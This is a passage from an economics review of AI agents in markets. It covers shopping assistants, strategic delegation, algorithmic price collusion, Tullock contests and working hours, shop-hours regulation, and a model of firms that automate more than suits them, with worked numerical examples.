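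Guo and colleagues also describe an "alignment paradox". Some buyers who chose the best product when it was shown beside the worst now see it beside the middle one. The assistant still ranks the best product first, and its price has fallen, but the fact that it costs more than the other option stands out more than before. These buyers switch to the middle product and lose more in quality than they save. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each buyer values quality, so the harm doesn't come from bad advice. Total consumer surplus still rises in these cases. Separately, the AI design that the platform prefers, an agent with the two better products, can leave both the platform and buyers as a group worse off than they were without AI.

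### Hidden fees and paid attention

Sellers can respond to better price comparison by moving part of the price into fees that buyers are less likely to notice. In models of hidden fees, customers who pay the fee subsidise those who avoid it. If assistants help half of the customers avoid a fee, sellers raise the advertised price to make up for the loss, and customers without an assistant pay both the higher price and the fee. In Varian's model, by contrast, one buyer's use of an agent benefits the other buyers.

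In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested this prediction in a simulated car-rental market, with language models as renters, assistants and six sellers. The sellers advertised about 70 dollars a day, although a rental cost them 80, and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and a pre-selected add-on. An assistant could cancel the add-on online, but the renter had to fill the tank to avoid the refuelling charge. Half of the renters received an assistant. When the sellers' rates and fees were fixed, having an assistant cut a renter's spending by 13.7 dollars a day. When the sellers could respond, they raised their daily rates by 4.4 dollars and lowered their fees, and the saving shrank to 8.7 dollars. Of that, 3.7 dollars came from assistants making sure that renters booked a car, since those who didn't had to take expensive taxis.

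A simpler model with fixed rules had forecast that renters without an assistant would pay 3.6 dollars more, but they paid only 0.4 more. The confidence interval ran from −0.6 to 1.3, so there was no clear increase. However, the result depended on the sellers. In a version with simple rule-following renters and sellers that defended high fees, people without assistants paid 5.6 dollars more. When Huang and Xiao switched to a different language model for the sellers, most of the fees disappeared. Sellers could also block most of the assistants' cancellations by accepting them only by phone, which cut the share that succeeded from 97 to 13 per cent.

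Unlike most people, these renters usually read the terms. They did so on 82.5 per cent of days, whereas field research has found that only 0.1 to 1 per cent of real shoppers open a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao therefore treat the findings as hypotheses about real markets.

Sellers may also pay to have agents inspect their products. According to Anderson and Renault, sellers already bid for prominent positions in search results, and the resulting order may not suit buyers, because the seller who gains most from being seen first may not have the best offer. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents. Inspecting a product uses a measurable amount of computing, so a platform can sell inspections as tokens and sellers can subsidise them. Subsidies could make search cheaper for buyers, but if only some sellers pay, agents may look at those sellers' products first.

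An agent can also reveal too much about the buyer it represents. To be useful, it needs a description of what the buyer wants, and *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that this description shapes what the agent tells the seller. A seller that can work out the most a buyer would pay can charge that buyer a personal price. Better comparison shopping then lowers prices less, because other buyers' agents no longer bring down the price for everyone.

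### Owners who choose aggressive agents

In the models described so far, each seller's agent tries to maximise its owner's profit. In the 1980s, John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas studied owners who do better by giving their agent a different goal. The agents in their models were human managers, but the same reasoning applies equally to software.

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each uses an agent to decide how much to produce. If they make Q units in total, buyers will pay 30 − Q more than the cost of each unit. When the rival makes q₂ units, an agent maximises its firm's profit by making (30 − q₂)/2. If both agents follow this rule, each firm makes 10 units, the margin is 10 per unit, and each owner earns 100.

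Now the first owner adds a bonus of b per unit to the agent's goal. The agent maximises

(30 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁ + b · q₁,

so it makes (30 + b − q₂)/2 units. The best bonus for the owner is 7.5, if the rival's agent still maximises profit. The first firm then makes 15 units and the second cuts back to 7.5. The margin falls to 7.5, but the first owner earns 112.5 and the second only 56.25. The owner therefore gains from having an agent with the wrong goal, because the rival gives way to it.

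If both owners choose their agents' bonuses this way, each picks a bonus of 6. Each firm makes 12 units at a margin of 6 and earns 72. If only one owner went back to a profit-maximising agent, that owner's profit would fall to 64. If the only options are a bonus of 6 and no bonus, the choice of agent is a prisoner's dilemma.

The trick works only if the rival knows the agent's goal and believes it won't change. Once the rival has settled on 7.5 units, the first owner would earn about 126.6 by secretly telling the agent to make 11.25 units instead of 15. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut its output so far. According to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011), delegation hurts all firms when they choose output at the same time, but when they commit one after another, it helps those that commit late.

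In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human manager's. For example, an owner doesn't have to pay a bonus that exists only in a program's objective. Hadfield and Koh warn that when AI agents bargain for people, this freedom could lead to a race to the bottom in the choice of preferences and destroy some of what the two sides are bargaining over.

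In the output race, however, the firms' loss is smaller than the buyers' gain:

| | Profit-maximising agents | Output-hungry agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms' profits** | 200 | 144 | −56 |
| **Consumer surplus** | 200 | 288 | +88 |
| **Total** | 400 | 432 | +32 |

Buyers save 4 on each of the 20 units they would have bought anyway, which transfers 80 from the firms to them. They also buy 4 more units, which earn the firms 24 in profit and give the buyers another 8 in surplus, so society gains 32. A regulator who stopped the owners' race to the bottom would therefore make society poorer.

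### Why price competition reverses the result

If the firms choose prices instead of quantities, owners prefer agents that are less aggressive than themselves. An aggressive agent helps its owner when firms choose quantities, because a rival that expects the firm to produce more will produce less. But a rival that expects the firm to charge less will usually lower its own price too, which hurts the owner.

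Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and the first firm's sales are 20 − 3p₁ + 2p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the firms' margins. The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the margins swapped. If both firms use profit-maximising agents, each agent chooses a margin of 5, and each firm sells 15 units and earns 75. If only the first owner tells its agent to aim for a higher margin, the most profitable margin for that owner is 5.71. The rival's agent responds with 5.24, and both firms gain, with the first earning 76.2 and the rival 82.3. If both owners instruct their agents to aim higher, each firm has a margin of 6 and earns 84. Compared with the case where both agents simply maximise profit, the firms together gain 18 and buyers lose 29, a net loss to society of 11.

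A similar distinction determines how fast owners want their pricing agents to learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two agents that gradually move from a high price to a low one. The low price is a dominant strategy, so both agents always end up there, and the owners choose only the learning speed. In one example, undercutting a high-priced rival raises a firm's profit from 8 to 9, while matching a low-priced rival reduces its loss from 3 to 1. The second gain is larger, so each agent cuts its price faster once the other has begun to. An owner who speeds up their own agent therefore also speeds up the rival's. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the owner does best with a slightly slower rate of about 0.91.

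If undercutting a high-priced rival brings the larger gain, both owners always want a faster agent, and the race has no equilibrium unless something limits their speed. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that although the algorithms will eventually reach the competitive price, regulators can't rely on them to keep prices low, because firms may prefer to get there slowly.

### Learning algorithms that keep prices high

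The cautious agents in the example keep prices high because their owners chose them to do so. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and his co-authors reported that learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without being instructed to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and dispute the usual explanation for the result.

Two sellers each use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. In each round, a seller's program chooses one of 15 prices. It keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn in the long run, given both sellers' prices in the previous round, and updates the table with the profits it earns. It tries random prices often at first and less often later. The programs don't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Each product costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, which is above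 cost because the products differ, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Across 1,024 pairs of programs, the average price ended up about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

To find out what keeps prices high, the researchers force one program to cut its price for one round. The rival then cuts its price too, and both prices climb back to where they were. Calvano and his co-authors took this as evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and reward cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in nearly all their pairs, but their further tests cast doubt on this interpretation. Forcing a program to raise its price triggered the same drop and recovery. In 914 pairs, the two programs returned to the same prices from any starting point, so their recovery after a price cut is not evidence of a strategy. A one-round price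 cut was usually unprofitable, but a seller that knew its rival's table could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average with the best possible deviation.

High prices also depended on the programs having learned together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired each program with one it had not learned with, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. Calvano and his co-authors had seen a similar drop when they changed the pairings, but their programs kept learning and prices partly recovered. Changing the pairings may therefore lower prices only temporarily if the algorithms keep learning once in use.

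High prices may not require punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and then set the price that looks best. If two such sellers happen to raise their prices at the same time, each loses few customers and may wrongly conclude that buyers don't mind paying more. The information available to the algorithm can also matter. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs that learned from what every possible price would have earned reached competitive prices, while programs that learned only from the prices they had charged ended up with higher ones.

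Q-learning learns too slowly for many markets. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for two million rounds, which would take nearly four years at one price change a minute. But in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs of the same kind of simulated market. Researchers have since run pricing experiments with language models, which don't need this training.

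### Unequal speed

Prices can also end up high simply because one seller reacts faster than the other. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed this in a 2023 paper. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites their paper for the finding that unequal pricing technology can raise prices and make them vary more between sellers.

In the price example with two similar products, suppose the first firm sets its price once a week and the second has an agent that responds within minutes. The slow firm knows that the fast one will choose the best reply to any price it sets. It would gain little from a low price, since the fast firm would lower its price too. It therefore chooses a margin of 5.71, and the fast firm undercuts it with 5.24. These are the same margins as when one owner appoints a cautious agent, and again both firms earn more than 75.

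This requires no agreement or threat, and neither firm needs to look beyond the current week. The slow firm also has little reason to react faster, because it would earn 75 instead of 76.2 if both firms reacted equally fast and chose their prices independently.

### Price war or tacit collusion

As with the cafés' opening hours, a price cut stays profitable for longer if rivals are slow to respond. When products are identical, it also stays profitable for longer if there are more sellers. Suppose n sellers share a market equally at a high price. One undercuts the rest and takes all the customers until the others respond after T days, and from then on nobody makes a profit. The seller that cut its price earns n times its usual profit for T days, so until day n × T it has earned more in total than if it had kept the high price. With two sellers and agents that respond in a day, that is day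 2. With ten sellers and agents that take 30 days to respond, it is day 300. An agent that plans three months ahead would therefore start a price war in the market with ten sellers but not in the one with two. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments confirm that collusion is harder with more firms.

In Varian's model with two sellers, buyers' agents make undercutting a rival more profitable, but they also make the price war that follows more costly by the same amount, so they do not break up tacit collusion. If 20 of the 100 buyers compare prices, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns about 100 extra for one day, and the price war afterwards costs it 100 a day. If 80 buyers compare prices, both figures are 400. Moellers, Stuehmeier and Wenzel modelled a related market in which buyers can pay to see a second price, and found that two sellers that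 meet repeatedly can also hold the monopoly price there. Shopping agents lower prices where sellers already compete, but they may not lower them where two sellers tacitly collude.

According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), sellers that share an AI model can also end up with prices above the competitive level, because the model makes their prices move together. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer might profit from selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. The sellers would then not need to deal with each other, because they would all buy the same agent from that developer.

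### When thin margins do harm

Society's gain of 32 from the output race leaves out what the lost profits would have paid for. Suppose each firm also spends 80 per period on research, which it can afford with a profit of 100 but not with a profit of 72. If one firm closes, the other becomes a monopolist and makes 15 units at a margin of 15. Consumer surplus falls to 112.5, from 200 before the race. Society is still slightly better off than before the race, with 257.5 instead of 240, because it pays for only one research budget. Whether the race did harm then depends on what the second firm's research would have achieved. Lucier and colleagues point out that better search could raise or lower investment. It rewards quality by helping buyers find good products, but it may also shrink the margins that pay for that quality.

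Profits can also give a firm a reason to be careful. Suppose a firm could save 400 by neglecting safety, but would lose all its customers once they found out. If it earns 100 per period and expects to stay in business for five more periods, it would risk 500 in future profits, so it keeps its product safe. If it earns only 72 per period, it would risk 360, so it neglects safety. Buyers may not notice for some time, and an agent that compares only prices will send them to the firm that has cut its costs. This danger is greatest where quality is hard to check before purchase. If buyers can see the difference in quality, or the law requires a minimum standard, margins can fall without leading firms to neglect safety.

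The count also treats a euro as worth the same to everyone. That is reasonable if the sellers are large companies and the buyers are ordinary households, but much less so if the sellers are freelance translators and the buyers are companies, because the 56 then comes out of the translators' income. Shareholders can move their money out of an industry with low margins, but a translator can't change profession as easily. If the rate per page falls by a quarter, a translator who needs the same income has to translate a third more pages.

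## Models of effort and working hours

Competition can lengthen a translator's day by lowering the rate per page. It can also do so even if the rate stays the same, when several translators bid for the same commission and only one gets it. The standard model of such contests goes back to Gordon Tullock, an American economist who in 1980 described two parties bidding for a political favour. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the model to elections, lawsuits, patents and bids to host the Olympic Games.

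### How much of the prize the effort uses up

In the simplest version, a party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If one contestant makes x units and the other y, the first can expect

100 · x / (x + y) − x.

If one contestant spends x on effort and the other spends y, one more unit of effort raises the first contestant's expected prize by 100 · y / (x + y)². The contestant keeps adding effort until this gain falls to 1, the cost of a unit. The contestants are in the same position, so x equals y, the condition becomes 100 / (4x) = 1, and x is 25. Each spends 25, wins the prize of 100 half the time, and keeps 25 on average. If they had tossed a coin for the prize instead, each would have kept 50 on average. Together they spend half the value of the prize on trying to win it, and this share is called rent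 dissipation.

For n equal contestants, a prize V and a unit cost c, each makes

(n − 1) · V / (n² · c)

units of effort. Ten contestants with a unit cost of 1 spend 9 each, so 90 of the 100 is gone, and each keeps 1 on average.

If AI halves the cost of effort for everyone, to c = 0.5, each contestant doubles their effort and spends as much as before. With two contestants, each makes 50 units of effort instead of 25 and still spends 25. With ten, each makes 18 units instead of 9 and still spends 9.

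In this model, the chance of winning depends only on a contestant's share of the total effort. Corchón notes that it therefore doesn't matter whether effort is measured in hours or minutes. An AI agent that doubles what every translator produces in an hour has the same effect as a change of units. Two translators who each work 25 hours still have equal chances, and an extra hour improves a translator's chances by as much as before, so neither has a reason to work less.

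This holds even if each extra hour is more tiring than the last. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models sporting races in which costs rise with the square of effort. Halving the cost of any given level of effort raises effort by only 41 per cent, but the total cost is again unchanged.

Whether anyone benefits from the extra effort depends on the contest. A client may get better sample translations from both bidders, while twice as much lobbying for the same monopoly benefits, at most, the people being lobbied. Corchón makes a similar distinction, arguing that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a contest that produces research.

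### Whether to buy the agent

So far, contestants have lowered their cost of effort for free. Suppose instead that each of two contestants can pay a fee of 10 for an AI agent that halves their cost of effort.

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for contests between unequal contestants. If only one contestant buys the agent, the formula gives 44.4 units of effort for the buyer and 22.2 for the other. Both spend 22.2, because the buyer's units cost half as much. The buyer wins two times in three and keeps 66.7 − 22.2 − 10 = 34.4 on average, while the other keeps 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1. If both buy the agent, each keeps 50 − 25 − 10 = 15.

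| | B does without | B buys the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A does without** | A keeps 25, B keeps 25 | A keeps 11.1, B keeps 34.4 |
| **A buys the agent** | A keeps 34.4, B keeps 11.1 | A keeps 15, B keeps 15 |

A contestant gains 9.4 by buying the agent if the rival does not buy one and 3.9 if the rival does, so buying is a dominant strategy. But when both buy, each ends up 10 poorer than if neither had, even though the agent works as its seller promised. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

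The contestants' combined loss of 20 is the seller's revenue, so it is a transfer rather than a waste, except for the cost of running the agents. If the agent were free, both contestants would use it and each would still keep 25. At any fee up to about 13.9, both buy it. Between 13.9 and 19.4 only one does, and above 19.4 neither does. A seller who auctioned exclusive use of the agent could get up to 33.3, the difference in payoff between being the only contestant with the agent and being the only one without it.

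A third contestant makes matters worse. Three equal rivals without agents keep 11.1 each. At a fee of 10, buying is still a dominant strategy, and when all three buy, each keeps 1.1. By the same formula, a contestant who refused while the other two bought would do best to make no effort, and would keep nothing. All three therefore buy, even though the fee takes nine tenths of what each would have kept without agents.

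### What makes hours rise

If a lower cost of effort only keeps hours level, something else must explain longer hours, and the simplest explanation is a larger prize. Spending rises in proportion to the prize, so doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises each of two rivals' spending from 25 to 50. AI could enlarge prizes by letting one winner do work that a client used to divide among several people.

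A more accurate ranking of the contestants has a similar effect. In the general form of the model, a contestant's chance of winning is

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ),

where the exponent r measures how reliably greater effort wins. If one translator puts in 30 hours and the other 20, the first wins 60 per cent of the time when r is 1 and 69 per cent when r is 2. For two rivals with r no greater than 2, each spends r · V / 4. With a prize of 100, that is 25 when r is 1, 37.5 when r is 1.5, and 50 when r is 2, at which point nothing is left of the prize. A client who has AI compare every line of every bid may raise the exponent. But if the bidders' agents all write much the same proposal, the client has less to go on. An exponent of 0.5 would cut each bidder's spending to 12.5.

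When r is 3, the same formula gives 75 each, or 150 per cent of the prize. Economists long debated whether contestants would overspend in this way. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, prove that they don't in any Nash equilibrium, because a contestant facing such a loss would rather stay out. Contestants instead vary their effort unpredictably. The proof accounts for the results of a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt with a prize of 8 dollars. Participants spent 56 per cent of the prize when r was 1, close to the predicted 50, and 84 per cent when r was 3.

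Real people may still overspend if they misjudge their chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models contestants who overestimate how much their effort affects the result, and their total spending can exceed the prize. Greater overconfidence also attracts more entrants, though contestants who are very overconfident put in less effort. A bidder who overrates their AI agent would plausibly behave the same way.

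Tiredness normally holds effort back, and agents don't get tired. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), N equal contestants use up a share of

(1/γ) · (N − 1)/N

of the prize, where γ measures how steeply costs rise with effort. For two people whose costs rise with the square of their effort, γ is 2 and the share is a quarter. If they hand the work to agents whose twelfth hour costs no more than the first, γ falls to 1 and the share rises to a half, although they are then spending money and not evenings.

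The change-of-units argument also fails if the effect of luck doesn't grow with output. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus, and luck can add or remove ten sales a month. If AI doubles the sales from an hour's work, luck matters less, so an extra hour is more likely to decide who wins. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest of this kind with many participants and costs that rise with the square of effort. In that contest, halving the cost of any given level of effort doubles what the contestants spend.

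When AI makes it cheaper to enter a contest, more rivals enter, and competition can use up the saving. Suppose bidders compete for a prize of 100, and preparing a bid costs 4 before any effort to improve it. Five bidders enter and spend 16 each on effort. Together they spend 20 on preparation and 80 on effort, which uses up the whole prize. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to 1, ten bidders enter and spend 9 each on effort. They now spend 10 on preparation and 90 on effort, so the total is still 100. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that contests over several rounds, by contrast, never use up the entire prize as long as their shortest possible length is finite, although the guaranteed remainder shrinks as that length grows.

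### The rat race

Long hours can also show an employer what kind of worker someone is. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, modelled workers of different ability who choose among assembly lines running at different speeds. The employer can't observe each worker's output, so it pays everyone on a line the average output of that line. Able workers therefore want to avoid sharing a line with less able ones, and they can do so by choosing a faster line.

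In an invented example of this race, half the workers are able and produce 100 a day, the other half produce 60, and, for simplicity, speed adds nothing to output. If everyone works on a comfortable line, each earns the average, 80. An able worker would pay 5 to avoid the strain of each extra notch of speed, and a less able worker would pay 10. An employer who opens a line three notches faster can pay 100 and attract the able workers, who are left with 85 after the strain. The others stay behind, and their pay drops to 60. The fast line would leave them with 70 after the strain, so they start to follow. They stop gaining from the move only when the line is four notches faster. The able workers then have 100 − 20 = 80, the same as on the comfortable line, and the others have 60 instead of 80.

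If AI halved the strain of each notch for everyone, the fast line would have to run eight notches faster to keep the others away. The able workers would again bear a strain of 20, so the saving would disappear, as it does in the contest. But if agents took over so much of the work that speed strained both groups equally, speed would no longer separate them. The able workers would gain nothing by working faster, and everyone could go back to the comfortable line, unless employers found another way to tell the groups apart.

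Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large law firms. Partners in these firms share income, so each wants colleagues who will work hard. They can't see who will, so when they decide on promotions they use the hours that junior lawyers (associates) bill to clients as an indicator. This gives associates who don't enjoy long hours a reason to work them anyway, which raises the hours needed to stand out. In equilibrium, associates work inefficiently long hours. Landers and colleagues found evidence for this in data they collected from two large firms. The incentive reverses after promotion. A partner shares the proceeds of an extra hour's work with all the other partners, so in the model partners work too little.

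Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, explain long hours differently. In their model, nobody, including the associates, knows at first which associates would make good partners. Associates who work longer hours take on more tasks, which lets the firm discover more good partners. The long hours are worthwhile if talented partners are much more productive than merely competent lawyers. The model also explains why firms dismiss competent associates whom they don't promote, because each one occupies a place in which the firm could try out somebody new. In the rat-race model of law firms, by contrast, every associate becomes a partner.

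Barlevy and Neal support their account with data on lawyers who have about ten years' experience in private firms. Those who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly earnings often rise. This is consistent with both an audition and a rat race, since a lawyer who is no longer seeking promotion doesn't need to prove anything by working long hours. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey in which more than half of the youngest associates said they would give up some salary for fewer billable hours. This is also consistent with both accounts, because associates may dislike the hours an audition requires but still think it worthwhile. The difference matters for policy because a limit on hours would end a wasteful race but would make an audition less informative.

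### Why people might choose leisure instead

One objection to all these models is that people who become more productive can work fewer hours. Economists analyse that choice by separating two effects of higher hourly pay. Suppose a translator earns 20 an hour and works 45 hours, for 900 a week. An AI agent lets her translate 50% more per hour, so at the same rate per page she earns 30 an hour. Taking an hour off now means giving up 30 instead of 20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But she is also better off, which is a reason to take more time off (the income effect). If she works 36 hours, she earns 1,080 a week and has nine more free hours.

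Theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger. If 1 per cent more income is worth the same to her however much she already has, the two effects cancel out and she keeps working 45 hours for 1,350. If it is worth less to her as her income grows, she works fewer hours.

Competition can remove this choice by lowering the price. If every translator has an agent and the rate per page falls by a third, she earns 20 an hour again. Her clients benefit, but she earns no more than before and has no reason to change her hours.

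Competition for a prize can keep rivals from taking AI's gains as leisure. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and AI has halved their cost of effort. If one stays at 25 units, which now cost 12.5, while the other makes 50, the first has a one-in-three chance of winning and an expected payoff of 33.3 − 12.5 = 20.8. Matching the other's 50 units would give it 25. Both would do better if they both stayed at 25 units, with 37.5 each, but a contestant who expected the other to do so could get 41.8 by making about 46 units.

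Leisure is therefore a realistic choice for people who set their own hours and are paid for what they produce at a steady price. It is much less realistic for people whose income depends on outperforming others. An employee with a fixed salary is in between, because finishing by three o'clock helps only if the employer doesn't assign more work and colleagues aren't competing for the same promotion.

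### Limits on hours

A limit on everyone can give contestants a shorter day that none would choose alone. If neither of two rivals for a prize of 100 may spend more than 15 on effort, both spend 15, and each still wins half the time but keeps 35 on average instead of 25. Laws of this kind often leave out the occupations where rat races are most likely. Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) notes that a single federal law, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, sets the rules for work schedules in the United States. The act requires overtime pay above 40 hours a week but exempts many professionals, including lawyers.

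Shop-closing laws are easier to study, because many governments have relaxed them at different times. *Evaluating the Impact of Sunday Trading Deregulation* (Genakos and Danchev, 2015) uses data from 30 European countries to compare those that loosened their Sunday rules between 1999 and 2013 with those that didn't. Deregulation raised retail employment, partly because new firms entered. Spending rose for some kinds of goods, and prices didn't change significantly. The paper also cites earlier estimates that deregulation raised employment by 4 to 6 per cent in the United States and by 5 to 12 per cent in the affected Canadian industries.

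Extra jobs don't show whether longer hours are a race to the bottom, because the café race would create them too. It matters more whether sales also rise, and the evidence on that is mixed. One American study in the review found that revenue rose by 4 to 11 per cent, which suggests that shops gained custom, though some of it may have come from other businesses. Two German studies found no effect on sales. *The employment effect of deregulating shopping hours* (Bossler and Oberfichtner, 2017) estimates that longer weekday hours added 0.4 workers per shop, or 4 per cent, in German food shops. More staff for the same sales would fit the café example, but another researcher, using the same data source and a similar method, found that employment fell by 1.5 per cent. Even if sales stayed flat, customers may have gained from shopping when it suited them.

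Small shops seem to do worse than large ones. Bossler and Oberfichtner trace the new jobs mainly to large shops and part-time work. Paul (2015), in *After work shopping?*, found that people in small German firms became less likely to work at all. In Italy, Rizzica, Roma and Rovigatti (2023), in *The Effects of Deregulating Retail Operating Hours*, studied a late-1990s reform that let municipalities deregulate shop hours. Retail employment rose by 2.4 per cent and the number of shops by 1.8 per cent, but jobs grew more in larger businesses, and the workforce shifted from the self-employed to permanent employees. *Organizational behaviour and firm performance*, on Italy's further liberalisation in 2012, reports that revenue and staff costs both rose, and its model predicts lower performance for the firms. Of the findings in these studies, this is the closest to the café owners' loss.

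None of these figures includes the value of an evening or a Sunday off. Genakos and Danchev say the benefits of a shared day of rest are very hard to quantify, and cite indirect evidence from American states that repealed their Sunday closing laws. Church attendance and donations fell after the repeals, and drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious. But closing laws also shut out students and part-timers who want to work on Sundays.

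Firms can use AI agents to get around such limits, because a law that restricts staff hours doesn't stop software from taking orders overnight. Suppose each rival in the contest with a limit of 15 can buy more effort from an agent at the same unit cost. Each then buys 10 more and is back to spending 25, so the limit still keeps their evenings free but no longer protects their income.

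## A model of firms that automate more than suits them

When a firm gives a worker's tasks to an AI agent, it saves a wage, but the worker has less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how competition to automate can then leave the firms themselves worse off. Each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing its own staff, while the fall in spending lowers sales at every firm in the market. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms as a group, and owners and workers both end up with less money.

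### Ten firms with a hundred workers each

Suppose ten firms make the same product. Each firm has 100 workers, who do one task each for a wage of 1. Each firm sells its output for 120, so its profit is 20. Workers spend four fifths of their wages on the product, which provides 80 of the 120, and other buyers spend the remaining 40. An AI agent can do a worker's task for 0.4, so each automated task saves s = 0.6.

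Workers who lose their jobs recover half of their income through new jobs or benefits. They would have spent four fifths of the other half on this product, so each automated task costs the ten firms together 0.4 in sales. In symbols, this loss is

ℓ = λ · (1 − η) · w,

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product, and η is the share of lost income that they recover.

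Each firm automates its easiest tasks first. Once it has automated a share α of them, handing over the next one costs k · α. With k = 1, that is about 0.2 for the 20th task and 0.56 for the 56th. Divided by the firm's number of tasks, the change in its profit is

s · α − ℓ · (average α of all N firms) − (k/2) · α².

A firm's own choice makes up only one Nth of the average, so an extra automated task costs it ℓ/N in sales, or 0.04. It keeps automating until the cost of handing over the next task reaches s − ℓ/N, which happens at

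α = (s − ℓ/N) / k = 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56.

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 0.4 and stop at

α = (s − ℓ) / k = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Per firm | No automation | Best for the firms | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks automated** | 0 | 20 | 56 |
| **Profit** | 20 | 22 | 15.5 |
| **Workers' income** | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| **Price per unit** | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
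| **Units that workers buy** | 66.7 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| **Units that others buy** | 33.3 | 35.7 | 41.0 |

By automating 56 tasks, each firm cuts its costs by 17.9 but loses 22.4 in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss rather than a transfer from workers to owners, because both groups lose. But part of what the firms lose goes to buyers, as in the café price war. The firms make as many units as before and sell them for less, so other buyers get more for their 40, and workers who keep their jobs get more for their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in discussing more productive AI, that their measure of welfare counts money and understates what people gain from lower prices.

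### Why foresight does not help

Every manager in this model knows exactly how layoffs affect sales. If the nine rivals automate 20 tasks each, a firm earns 22 by doing the same and 28.5 by automating 56. If the rivals automate 56 each, the firm earns 9.0 by automating 20 and 15.5 by automating 56. In both cases, automating 56 tasks earns the firm 6.5 more. A firm can do little to protect its own sales by automating less, because nine tenths of the lost spending it prevents would have hit its rivals.

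A monopolist that owned all ten firms would bear the whole loss of 0.4 per task and stop at 20 tasks per firm. Two competing firms would automate 40 tasks each, and in a market with very many firms, each would automate 60. More competition therefore makes the outcome worse for owners and workers. The model leaves out the usual harm from monopoly, since its firms can't raise the price by producing less.

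Profits fall below their starting level only if firms automate more than twice the share that would be best for them. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their income. With very many firms, each automates exactly twice the best share, so its profit is the same as before any automation.

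### What better AI changes

"Better" AI can mean AI that produces more, costs less or is easier to install, and these affect the gap differently. AI that produces more widens it. Suppose an agent produces 20 per cent more per task than a worker. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of the market. But all ten firms automate more, so their shares stay equal and the extra output only lowers the price. In the example, each firm automates about 70 tasks instead of 56, though the best number for the firms is still 20, and its profit drops to 9.3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

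If AI becomes cheaper instead, the gap stays the same. At a cost of 0.2 per task, each firm automates 76 tasks when 40 would be best. It earns 21.5, which is more than the 20 it started with but less than the 28 it could have earned.

As AI becomes easier to install, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them first widens and then disappears. With k = 0.56, each firm automates all 100 tasks when about 36 would be best, and earns 12. Firms can't automate more than 100 tasks, so the best number catches up as k falls further. With k = 0.2, each firm still automates all 100 tasks, and this is now best for the firms. Profits rise to 30 per firm, while workers' income falls to 50. Owners now gain and workers lose, so the race no longer hurts everyone who takes part. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against seeing the gap's disappearance as good news. For an economy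 in which AI does most of the work, they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

### Six remedies

Before that point, they favour a tax on each automated task. They compare it with five other remedies, which have the following effects in the example:

| Remedy | Tasks each firm automates | Best number for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 56 | 20 |
| **Basic income that adds 10 to each firm's sales** | 56 | 20 |
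| **Tax of 25 per cent on profits** | 56 | 20 |
| **Half of all profits go to workers** | 54 | 20 |
| **Five of the ten firms hold back together** | 40 in those five, 56 in the others | 20 |
| **Retraining that halves workers' lost income** | 58 | 40 |
| **Tax of 0.36 per automated task** | 20 | 20 |

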